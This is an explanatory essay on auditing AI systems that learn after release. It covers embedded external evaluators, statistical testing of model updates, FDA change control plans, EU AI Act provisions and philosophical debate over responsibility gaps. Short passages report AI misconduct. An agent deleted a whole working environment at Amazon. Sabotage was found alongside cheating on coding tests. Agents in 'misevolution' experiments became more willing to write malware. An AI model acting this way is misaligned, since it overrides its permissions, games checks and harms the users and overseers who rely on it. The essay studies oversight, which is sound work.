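In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four evaluators, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Further details appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the documents collected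 in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as an employee could | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
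| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training | Four months; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publication |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests of their behaviour, and many transcripts | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
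| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal calculations of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Much of this is the evidence that helped three of the four teams in the blind experiment. But OpenAI's terms give less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also spoke of employee-like access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

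In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx says the conversations matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

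Anthropic's arrangement is more generous. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what METR publishes. It can still remove evidence, and did so in METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it.

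Under these arrangements, a company's evaluators examine the evidence and give everyone else their professional opinion. Financial audits work in much the same way, but financial auditors have shared standards, and many countries legally require companies to be audited. Anthropic and OpenAI let these evaluators in voluntarily and negotiated the terms themselves.

### Is a written program really so easy to audit?

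A self-trained system should be compared with real written programs, which can also be hard to audit. Large ones run to millions of lines, and no single person understands them. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers between 1999 and 2015 over money that seemed to be missing from their accounts. Horizon, the accounting program that recorded the losses, had bugs that could create false shortfalls. Although people had written every line of Horizon, the managers could not establish this in the High Court until 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*.

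For years, the managers' main obstacle was that they could not get the evidence. Horizon's developer, Fujitsu, kept a log of known errors. Once the court had it, experts could identify individual bugs, explain how each one produced a false figure and look for the branches it had affected. A self-trained system presents the same problem of access, but even if its developer handed over everything, experts would still have to work out by experiment what rule its weights implement.

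A stronger objection is that the people these systems replace can be harder to audit. A loan officer who turned down the translator may not remember why, or may sincerely give a reason that played no part in the decision. Nobody can put the officer back in the same state of mind and change one detail of the application. If a model's weights are frozen, an investigator can resubmit the translator's application with "freelance" changed to "salaried" and see whether the answer changes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue on these grounds that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions, provided the law requires their owners to keep the necessary records.

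This is also true of self-trained systems. Training adds another advantage, because developers can log a training run and repeat it with one thing changed, whereas an employer can't repeat a loan officer's upbringing. Li and colleagues repeated a run this way to measure the harm from invalid questions.

However, a training run can be hard to repeat exactly. The developer needs the same starting weights, the same random choices and the same order of calculation. Computers that share a calculation among many chips may add the numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding slightly. In a self-training loop, a tiny difference can change one puzzle, which then changes later ones. An investigator may therefore need many runs to tell the effect of a deliberate change from chance, which is affordable for a small research model but very expensive for a commercial one.

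A developer that keeps its logs and checkpoints can give the translator better evidence than a loan officer's memory. The investigator can establish that the word "freelance" changed this decision, and perhaps a thousand others like it, but those findings cover only the cases somebody thought to try. With the written program, the investigator can read one line and know that it will reject every applicant above 40%, including those who have not yet applied.

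## How can a system that keeps learning after release be checked?

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Users quickly began sending it abusive messages, Tay began posting offensive ones, and Microsoft shut it down 16 hours after launch. Microsoft had some reason to expect better, since its similar chatbot Xiaoice had already talked with 15 million people in China.

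An auditor who tested Tay on 22 March could have written an accurate report that was useless two days later. Tay is only partly an example of learning, though, because some of its worst posts just repeated what users had told it to repeat.

An audit describes the version the auditor tested. Traditional approval of medical software, for example, assumes that the product stays the same throughout its life, as *Predetermined Change Control Plans* points out. Once a system has changed, the old result is only indirect evidence about the new version, and that evidence gets weaker with every further change.

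Losing the old version also makes it hard to investigate past decisions. Suppose a lender refuses the translator a loan in March, and the translator complains in September. If the lender's model retrains every night, it has changed about 180 times by then, and resubmitting the application would only show what the September model does. The lender needs a copy of the March model, which takes little storage if the model is small. A lender that rents a large model can't keep a copy itself. AI companies often let customers choose a dated version, but they eventually withdraw the old ones.

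### What changes after release

A system can change after release through its weights, its stored memory or its tools, and today's products differ a good deal in which of these they allow.

| What changes | Example at a lender | Where it happens today | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model retrains every night on new repayments | Many recommendation and advertising systems; in most chatbots, only when the developer issues a new version | A copy of the weights from the date of the decision |
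| Stored memory | An agent keeps notes on earlier applications and consults them | Many chatbots and agents, usually with separate notes for each user or organisation | A dated copy of the notes |
| Tools | An agent writes a script for averaging irregular income and saves it for reuse | Some agents, mainly for programming and office work | Every version of the script, and a record of when the agent ran it |

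So a typical chatbot's weights are frozen between releases, even if the chatbot seems to be getting to know its user. The other two rows still matter, because in the misevolution experiments, agents whose weights never changed became much less cautious. An auditor can at least read notes and scripts, but each customer may have a different set, so testing a new account with an empty memory means testing a system that few customers use.

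### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a lender uses a model to read applicants' incomes from their bank statements. The model has been wrong 1% of the time, and staff can check 500 readings a day. How many readings must they check to find out whether an update has raised the error rate to 2%?

The answer depends on how often they are willing to be wrong. A common choice is 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the error rate has not changed, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of noticing if it really has doubled. The number of checked cases needed from each version is then approximately

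*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new error rates, and 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, this comes to 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

If staff already have 2,300 checked readings from the old version, they need until the fifth day to collect as many from the new one. But if the model updates daily, it is on its fifth version by then, and no version has contributed more than 500 readings. Staff can pool the readings to learn something about the week as a whole, but they can't learn much about any single version. Comparing two versions with 500 readings each would miss a doubling of the error rate about three times in four.

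Gradual change is even harder to detect. If each daily update adds a tenth of a percentage point to an error rate of 1.0%, the rate doubles in ten days. To distinguish 1.0% from 1.1% with the same reliability, staff would need about 163,000 readings from each version, which is nearly a year's work. Staff who compare each version only with the previous one will probably see nothing wrong on any of the ten days. Comparing the latest version with the original would work much better.

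Bank statements are also an easy case, because a person can immediately check whether the system read one correctly. To check a lending decision, the lender has to wait months or years to see whether an accepted applicant repays.

### What slower updates would buy

The lender could freeze the model so that it stops changing. Staff would then finish their test on the fifth day, and the result would hold for as long as the bank statements stayed much the same. But if a popular bank redesigned its statements, a frozen model might misread them until someone retrained it, whereas a model that learned from each day's corrections might adapt within days.

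The lender can compromise by saving up corrections and releasing them in batches. If it releases each update before testing it, it uses an untested version for about 4.6 days after each release. That is two-thirds of the time with weekly updates, 15% with monthly ones and 5% with quarterly ones. With monthly updates, a correction takes an average of 15 days to take effect. The lender can avoid using untested versions by running each new version in the background on real statements until it passes, which adds about five days to the delay.

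A fixed test set is faster. The lender keeps a few thousand statements whose incomes staff have already confirmed, and runs every new version on them before release. This takes minutes, so even a daily update can be fully tested. The lender may also need fewer statements, because the old and new versions are tested on the same ones. About 800 would be enough if the new version repeated all the old version's mistakes and made as many new ones, but the lender would still need about 2,300 if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated.

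The lender can also choose which cases go into the set. If one applicant in a hundred is a freelancer, staff who check 500 ordinary cases a day would need 460 days to see 2,300 freelancers. They could probably collect that many from the archives much sooner.

A fixed test set gets out of date. It contains no statements in next year's format, and a lender that insists on a good score may reject an update that reads the new format well and the old one slightly worse. Reusing the set also makes its scores less reliable, because developers who try many updates and keep whichever scores best will sometimes pick one that was merely lucky on those statements. The lender therefore has to replace some of the statements regularly, but each replacement makes it harder to compare scores from year to year.

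### A plan for changes to medical devices

Medical device manufacturers normally have to go back to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also let them submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without asking again.

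The FDA's current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The December 2024 version calls these parts the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment, and explains each in detail.

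In the description, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it will be able to test. It states whether people or software will make each change, how often, and whether every device will change the same way or each hospital's copy will adapt separately. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The modification protocol covers four subjects:

1. how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test data separate from the training data;
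2. what will trigger retraining, and which parts of the system it may alter;
3. how the manufacturer will test the new version, including the pass mark;
4. how it will release the update, inform users and monitor the results.

The FDA wants the new version compared with both the original device and the most recent version, which helps detect small changes that add up over many updates. If an update can't meet the pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning to an earlier version.

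In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and then of all the changes together, because two changes that are harmless on their own may interact badly.

The guidance illustrates the limits of such a plan with a hypothetical intensive care monitor. The monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. If the retrained model gives fewer false alarms and detects nearly as many real emergencies as before, the manufacturer can release it. But if the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A manufacturer that departs significantly from its plan risks having the FDA seize its devices or seek a court order against it.

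### Fibresolve, version 2

Fibresolve is software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes the software.

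The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it reverts to the first version when any of those is missing. Under the plan, the developers had to show that any drop in performance from the old version to the new one was less than ten percentage points, both in detecting the disease and in ruling it out. The new version also had to meet the minimum standards set for the original.

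Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version detected 34 of the 83 and the new one 37. Of the 217 patients without the disease, the old version correctly cleared 188 and the new one 191. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and these totals imply that the new one was right about eight of them. Ten coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence of improvement. It is much better evidence that the update did no serious harm. The 95% confidence interval for the change in detection rate ran from 1.2 percentage points worse to 9.1 better, well inside the permitted margin.

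That margin was generous. The original detected only 41% of cases, so a loss of ten points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the update only on patients from the original study. Any fixed test set has this weakness, though reusing the patients also made the comparison quick and exact.

Fibresolve doesn't learn while in use. People designed the change, trained the new network, tested it and released it. Manufacturers seem to have typically used these plans this way so far, although the FDA says it will also consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on them. An FDA official said in late 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. Plans of any kind were still uncommon that year. *Machine Learning-Enabled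 Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted them in 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7%) that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology.

### The EU's rules for systems that learn

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to many more kinds of product, and its definition of AI allows for systems that adapt. Its stricter rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the rules would cover the one that refused the translator.

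Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the inputs it later learns from. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and have measures for dealing with any loops that remain. A lender that refuses freelancers has this problem, because it never collects evidence that they repay. It could reduce the problem by granting a small share of loans at random, but that costs money. The article doesn't specify how much reduction is enough.

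Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act's amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial under Article 43(4) if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

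This is close to the American approach, but some systems get less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, whereas under the AI Act the provider of a credit-scoring system generally carries out its own conformity assessment. The company that wants the freedom to make changes therefore also decides whether it has described them well enough, and a regulator may not examine that decision until something has gone wrong.

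None of this yet protects the translator. In July 2026, the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The reasons it gives include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. The new dates appear in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026:

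| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Those in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay covers the requirements for systems themselves, including the one on feedback loops. Until the delay ends, Article 43(4) has little effect, because it only excuses providers from repeating an assessment that they don't yet have to make. European Parliament Research also reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October, and it covers how a provider manages quality. Companies that want to prepare early therefore have no official standard for testing a system that keeps learning.

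### Changes that nobody can list in advance

Both approaches attach a human decision to every change they permit, so an investigator has someone to ask about it. With automatic updates, that person approves only the boundaries and may never look at an individual update. But even that is more than Tay's users had. (Neither approach settles who must compensate the victim if a permitted change causes harm.)

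They work only if someone can state the range of change beforehand. This was easy for Fibresolve, since its developers knew they wanted to add three facts about each patient. It is much harder for an agent that writes its own notes and tools, because developers let it do so in the hope that it will find methods they did not think of.

A developer could avoid this problem by setting limits on results instead of listing the changes. The lender might put no limit on what its model learns from new repayments, provided that the error rate on the fixed test set stays below 2%, both overall and for freelancers. Nobody would then have to predict what the weights will encode. But the test would protect only the groups and cover only the kinds of behaviour that somebody had chosen to test. A plan that tested only bug fixing would have allowed the notes that made one coding agent more willing to write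 malware in the misevolution experiments.

For such agents, it may be more practical to restrict what they can do than to predict what they will learn. A lender could let an agent write any scripts for averaging a freelancer's income, run them only on copies of the data, and block the agent from refusing an application without a person's approval. An auditor can check these restrictions once, and they remain in force however much the agent changes, as long as it can't alter them. The restrictions don't ensure that the agent's income figures are right, so the person who approves a refusal still has to check those figures.

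## If nobody could foresee the behaviour, is anybody responsible?

In 2004, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would do harm that nobody could fairly be blamed for. Philosophers still disagree about this, mostly because they disagree about what a person needs to foresee to be responsible, and when. For example, a developer might have been unable to predict that a model would refuse to help a particular translator, but may still have known at release that it would wrongly refuse somebody.

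### Matthias's argument

People usually divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its operator. The maker describes what the machine will do in normal use, and an operator who runs it that way accepts the consequences. Matthias writes that someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but that the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the loss. For example, a vehicle on Mars might fall into a hole while a technician on Earth is steering it through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive.

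Machines that learn in use upset this arrangement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, in response to surroundings that its maker can neither predict nor control.
3. The maker therefore lacks the knowledge and control needed to be responsible for some of the machine's actions.
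4. The operator lacks them too, because no manual can describe in advance what the machine will do.
5. So neither of them is responsible for those actions.

Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such machines and concludes that morality and the law must find a new way to deal with the harm they do.

One of the examples is an adaptive elevator system that uses reinforcement learning to keep waiting times short in a tall office building. It leaves an executive standing on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest possible average wait. But the system has been adjusting itself to the building's traffic, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this delay.

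Matthias sees such systems as part of a longer history in which programmers gradually give up control. A coder writes every statement, and can find any error, fix it and answer for it. An expert system draws conclusions from written rules. Its builder no longer decides the order in which it applies them, but can still read and correct each one. A neural network has no rules to read, and if it also learns in use, test results soon go out of date. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. Finally, software agents and robots act where their maker may not see them. Matthias calls the programmer at this stage a "creator of software organisms".

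Matthias also claims that errors are a necessary feature of reinforcement learning. A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, and some will turn out badly. Its maker has to permit these errors, because removing them would also stop the learning.

A system has to make errors while it learns, but the developer can often choose where the learning happens. AlphaZero made its early blunders in games against itself, where they harmed nobody. A developer who trains a lending model in a simulator and then freezes its weights doesn't need to experiment on real borrowers. The model will still make mistakes, but only because its training was imperfect. Matthias thought that practically useful systems would have to keep learning in use, but most of today's chatbots have frozen weights between releases. The claim that errors are necessary therefore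 applies mainly to systems that keep learning in use, and somebody has decided to let those systems experiment on real passengers or borrowers.

### The particular act or the kind of risk

The argument's first premise doesn't specify which facts a person must know. If they must know what the machine will do on a particular occasion, hardly anyone is responsible for what a learning machine does. But people don't usually apply such a strict test to one another. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't have known when the seizure would come and couldn't control the car once it did, but knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive anyway. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car can't predict when or where it will crash,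 but knows that such cars sometimes hit cyclists.

Matthias comes close to accepting this in a note, suggesting that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a system if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. Matthias treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. But it is a large concession, because a warning can only describe a kind of risk, not a particular delay that nobody can predict. If omitting that warning is blameworthy, then a maker can be at fault without being able to predict any single action.

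Another note deals with statistical knowledge, such as a manufacturer's knowledge that 97% of its elevators operate within 1% of their best possible performance. Matthias replies that this doesn't guarantee against errors, so it isn't a useful answer to the question of responsibility. It's hard to see why a guarantee should be necessary. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 2% of the people who would repay. Among 1,000 such people, the lender should expect about 20 wrongful refusals, and the chance of none is about two in a billion. The lender can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee wrongful refusals just because it didn't know which people would be refused.

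Still, Matthias is right that a statistic doesn't settle who is to blame. It shows that the lender took a risk, which may have been worth taking. If the loan officers whom the model replaced used to refuse 5% of good borrowers, switching to the model may have been the right decision, even for the translator, who had a better chance of a loan than before. In a similar example from Matthias, a program looks for lung cancer in places with no specialist, and its designers have deliberately made it give more false alarms so that it will miss fewer cancers. Matthias says that nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if the program's limits are well known. That seems right, but the reason is that the programmer made a sensible choice, and that reason would hold even if every false alarm were predictable.

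Critics who say that foreseeing the kind of risk is enough have to say how broad a "kind" can be, since anyone can foresee that something may go wrong. A reasonable test is whether the description of the risk is specific enough to suggest a precaution. The shared mistakes that majority voting entrenches pass this test, because a developer can check a sample of the labels. The sabotage that Anthropic's researchers found alongside cheating on coding tests would not have passed it before 2025, because developers had little reason to look for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain when the consequences are unforeseeable.

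### Is there a gap at all?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a case where a system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anybody for what the system did. Königs imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle, can't predict how it will behave, and makes no effort to find or reduce the risks. When the vehicle injures bystanders, the engineer is plainly to blame. So a system's autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness, let alone malice. Anyone who believes in gaps has to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one. Königs doesn't rule out such cases, but says that nobody has specified them.

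Self-training may create a responsibility gap. If a hand-written program sabotages a safety tool, somebody wrote the sabotage, either deliberately or through a mistake that a reviewer could have found. But a team that trained a model in 2023 with every precaution then known could have ended up with the same sabotage and deserved no blame. Königs could answer that this is an ordinary accident, like a bridge that collapses because of a flaw nobody could have detected, and that calling it a gap adds nothing.

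The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend the comparison with bridges. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) explains their view that society can accept some blameless failures if engineers have made the risk as low as the technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable. But while engineers have a good idea of what reasonable care means for a bridge, it is disputed whether anyone does for AI. That reply is still persuasive in late 2026, because most of the EU's technical standards for high-risk AI have yet to appear.

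Königs also argues that gaps would do little harm if they did exist, because developers who stopped taking care, thinking they couldn't be blamed, could then be blamed again. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that nobody can coherently believe in a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it, just as a calamity that bothers no one isn't a calamity. They disagree partly about the word "gap". Königs says that if it means a troubling absence of responsibility, we should simply conclude that there are no gaps. A more practical worry is that blame discourages carelessness only if other people can detect the carelessness, and an investigator who can't tell a careless training run from a careful one can't direct blame at the right developer.

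In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. They probably can, since they already hold one another responsible in many unfamiliar situations. But Matthias could ask whether the extension would be fair, because a flexible practice can also let people blame someone who merely happened to be nearby.

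Himmelreich (2019) attacks the premise about control, using the example of a military commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. If the weapon attacks when the commander gives the order, and would not have attacked without it, Himmelreich argues that the commander has control over whether the harm occurs, even without steering the weapon. A lender that deploys a model has control over its refusals in the same sense. But Himmelreich sets aside the question of knowledge, so this answers only half of Matthias's first premise. It also makes control very easy to have. The executive would not have been delayed if the elevator company had never installed its elevators, but that does little to settle whether the company deserves blame.

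### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

Nobody chose to refuse the translator, but people did choose to build the system and release it. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms are blameless, and people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is whether people have built the machines so that the risk is morally acceptable.

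Others hold the person who hands over the task responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes Ezio Di Nucci's version of this view. Suppose a hospital has too few resources for all its patients, and its staff use AI to run a lottery that gives some patients better odds for reasons of fairness. In his view, the staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board divided to match those odds. The comparison fits the lottery well because the staff know the odds and chose them. With a self-trained lending model, nobody chose the odds that a freelancer faces, and the lender can only estimate them by testing.

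Tracing also leads to blame only if the earlier choice was bad. Suppose the driver with epilepsy has had no seizures for ten years, takes the prescribed medicine, and has a doctor's permission to drive. The seizure and the injury are the same, but most people would blame this driver much less, or not at all. A developer who tested a model thoroughly before release is in a similar position. The investigator can trace the harm to the release and find that it was reasonable to release the model.

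Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* avoids this problem by separating responsibility from blame. It starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through no fault of their own, runs over a child. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous to call the death bad luck and drive on. According to Kiener, anyone who causes a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against is "strictly answerable" for it. The driver owes the child's parents an account of what happened, an assurance of having taken care, and perhaps an apology.

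By this standard, the developer and the lender both owe the translator an answer, however careful they were. The answer can be short and doesn't have to explain the model's internal calculations. Kiener admits that most philosophers don't recognise this as a form of moral responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, says the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgement. Even if Kiener is right, Matthias's question about blame remains. But a developer with a duty to answer would have to say more than that nobody could have predicted the behaviour.

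### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues from an imagined war crime. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and it has not malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for someone else. Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

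If the programmers warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the military accepted that risk. The programmers also built a system that learns from experience, so it will make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander ordered the weapon's deployment, but if it really chooses its own targets, the commander didn't control the choice. We can properly blame the machine only if we could punish it, and real punishment requires that it suffer in a way that could move us to pity. Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths in it.

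This supports Matthias less than it may seem to. Sparrow considers weapons that are autonomous only in that nobody can always predict what they will do, and accepts that these might be like long-range artillery. An officer who fires a gun knows that some shells will miss, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. The harder cases are machines whose actions reflect something like beliefs and desires of their own. A lending model that has trained itself is unpredictable, but nothing suggests that it has anything like beliefs or desires, so by Sparrow's reasoning the lender is in the same position as the officer. It is less clear how this reasoning applies to an agent that pursues a goal for days and rewrites its own notes.

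Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. When child soldiers kill civilians, Sparrow says, nobody is in control and nobody is responsible for the deaths. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same example to reach the opposite conclusion, that the officer who sent the child is responsible. Most people will probably agree that the officer is responsible, but sending a child to war is already a serious wrong, whatever the child then does. The example therefore can't show that an officer is responsible when the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon was reasonable.

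Königs questions Sparrow's claim that a just war needs somebody to be responsible for every death. Whether an army spares civilians doesn't depend on whom a court could blame. Sparrow's deeper reason is that killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths is disrespectful, because it treats them like vermin. Königs answers that an army can show respect in other ways, such as by putting up monuments, and above all by using whichever weapons kill the fewest civilians. Saving lives surely matters more than a symbol of respect. But Sparrow also says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, and they can't learn this from a monument.

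### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, any of which might arise in the translator's case. Much of this dispute instead treats responsibility as a single thing that is either present or missing.

A culpability gap is the one Matthias described. The translator has suffered a wrong, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own decisions to each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from an opaque system. A loan officer who can only repeat the model's output is in the same situation.

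A public accountability gap can arise when a government agency automates its decisions. Public officials owe citizens an explanation, but much of the agency's discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite cases in which contractors for American states could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes about welfare benefits. If the translator had applied to a public loan scheme, the reason for the refusal might have been a trade secret.

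The other gap, in active responsibility, arises before anything has gone wrong. People who build or use a system may not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the training or motivation to do so. A manager may sincerely believe that a new product helps the public and that its effect on privacy is somebody else's concern. The unpredictability of a system doesn't excuse this gap and is, if anything, a reason to take more care.

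Separating the gaps helps because closing one can leave the others open. A lender could accept the blame and apologise without being able to tell the translator why the model refused. It could publish a full technical explanation while its engineers still thought fairness to freelancers was not their job. Only the culpability gap depends much on what anyone could foresee. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope to narrow all four through "meaningful human control". This means designing the technology and the organisation around it to respond to the relevant human reasons and to match what people can do. A self-trained system makes that harder, because its developers must first find out which reasons it responds to.

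### Many hands, and the nearest pair

On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep without closing the doors, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made the flooding worse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster to illustrate the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in 1980 with public officials in mind, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s.

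Several people were at fault on the ferry, and the difficulty was working out each one's share, whereas in Matthias's cases nobody was at fault. The two problems are easy to confuse when a system has trained itself. One company may supply the starting model, another the simulator and the scoring rule, and the lender decides when to update. If each of them blames the others, the translator can't tell whether none of them was at fault or all of them were partly at fault.

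Kiener thinks there is an abundance of responsibility where Matthias sees a gap, because several people can each be answerable for the whole of an accident. On Kiener's account, people miss this because they imagine responsibility as a pie, in which each extra person leaves a smaller slice for the others. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole accident, although one may have a stronger duty to do so than the other.

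In practice, when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the one person closest to it, who is not always the right person to blame. M. C. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The safety driver in the Uber case is one example.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, find the same pattern in an outage at Amazon. In December 2025, the company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a fault in a service that shows customers their costs. It deleted the whole working environment to rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but had never extended this rule to AI agents.

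Narrower permissions would have prevented the failure, and Medsker and Virmani recommend them, so they go too far when they say that no human could have prevented it. But they are right that nobody could have stepped in once the agent had started, and that the term "user error" draws attention away from whoever decided what the agent could do without approval.

The same thing could easily happen at the lender if it required an employee to approve every refusal. Medsker and Virmani say that real oversight requires information about why the system proposes an action, time to consider it, and the power to stop it. An employee who has 20 seconds for each application and sees only a score has at most the power to stop it. If that employee approves the translator's refusal, the lender can point to the signature, but the decision that matters is the one to allow only 20 seconds for each application.

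### Blaming the organisation or the machine

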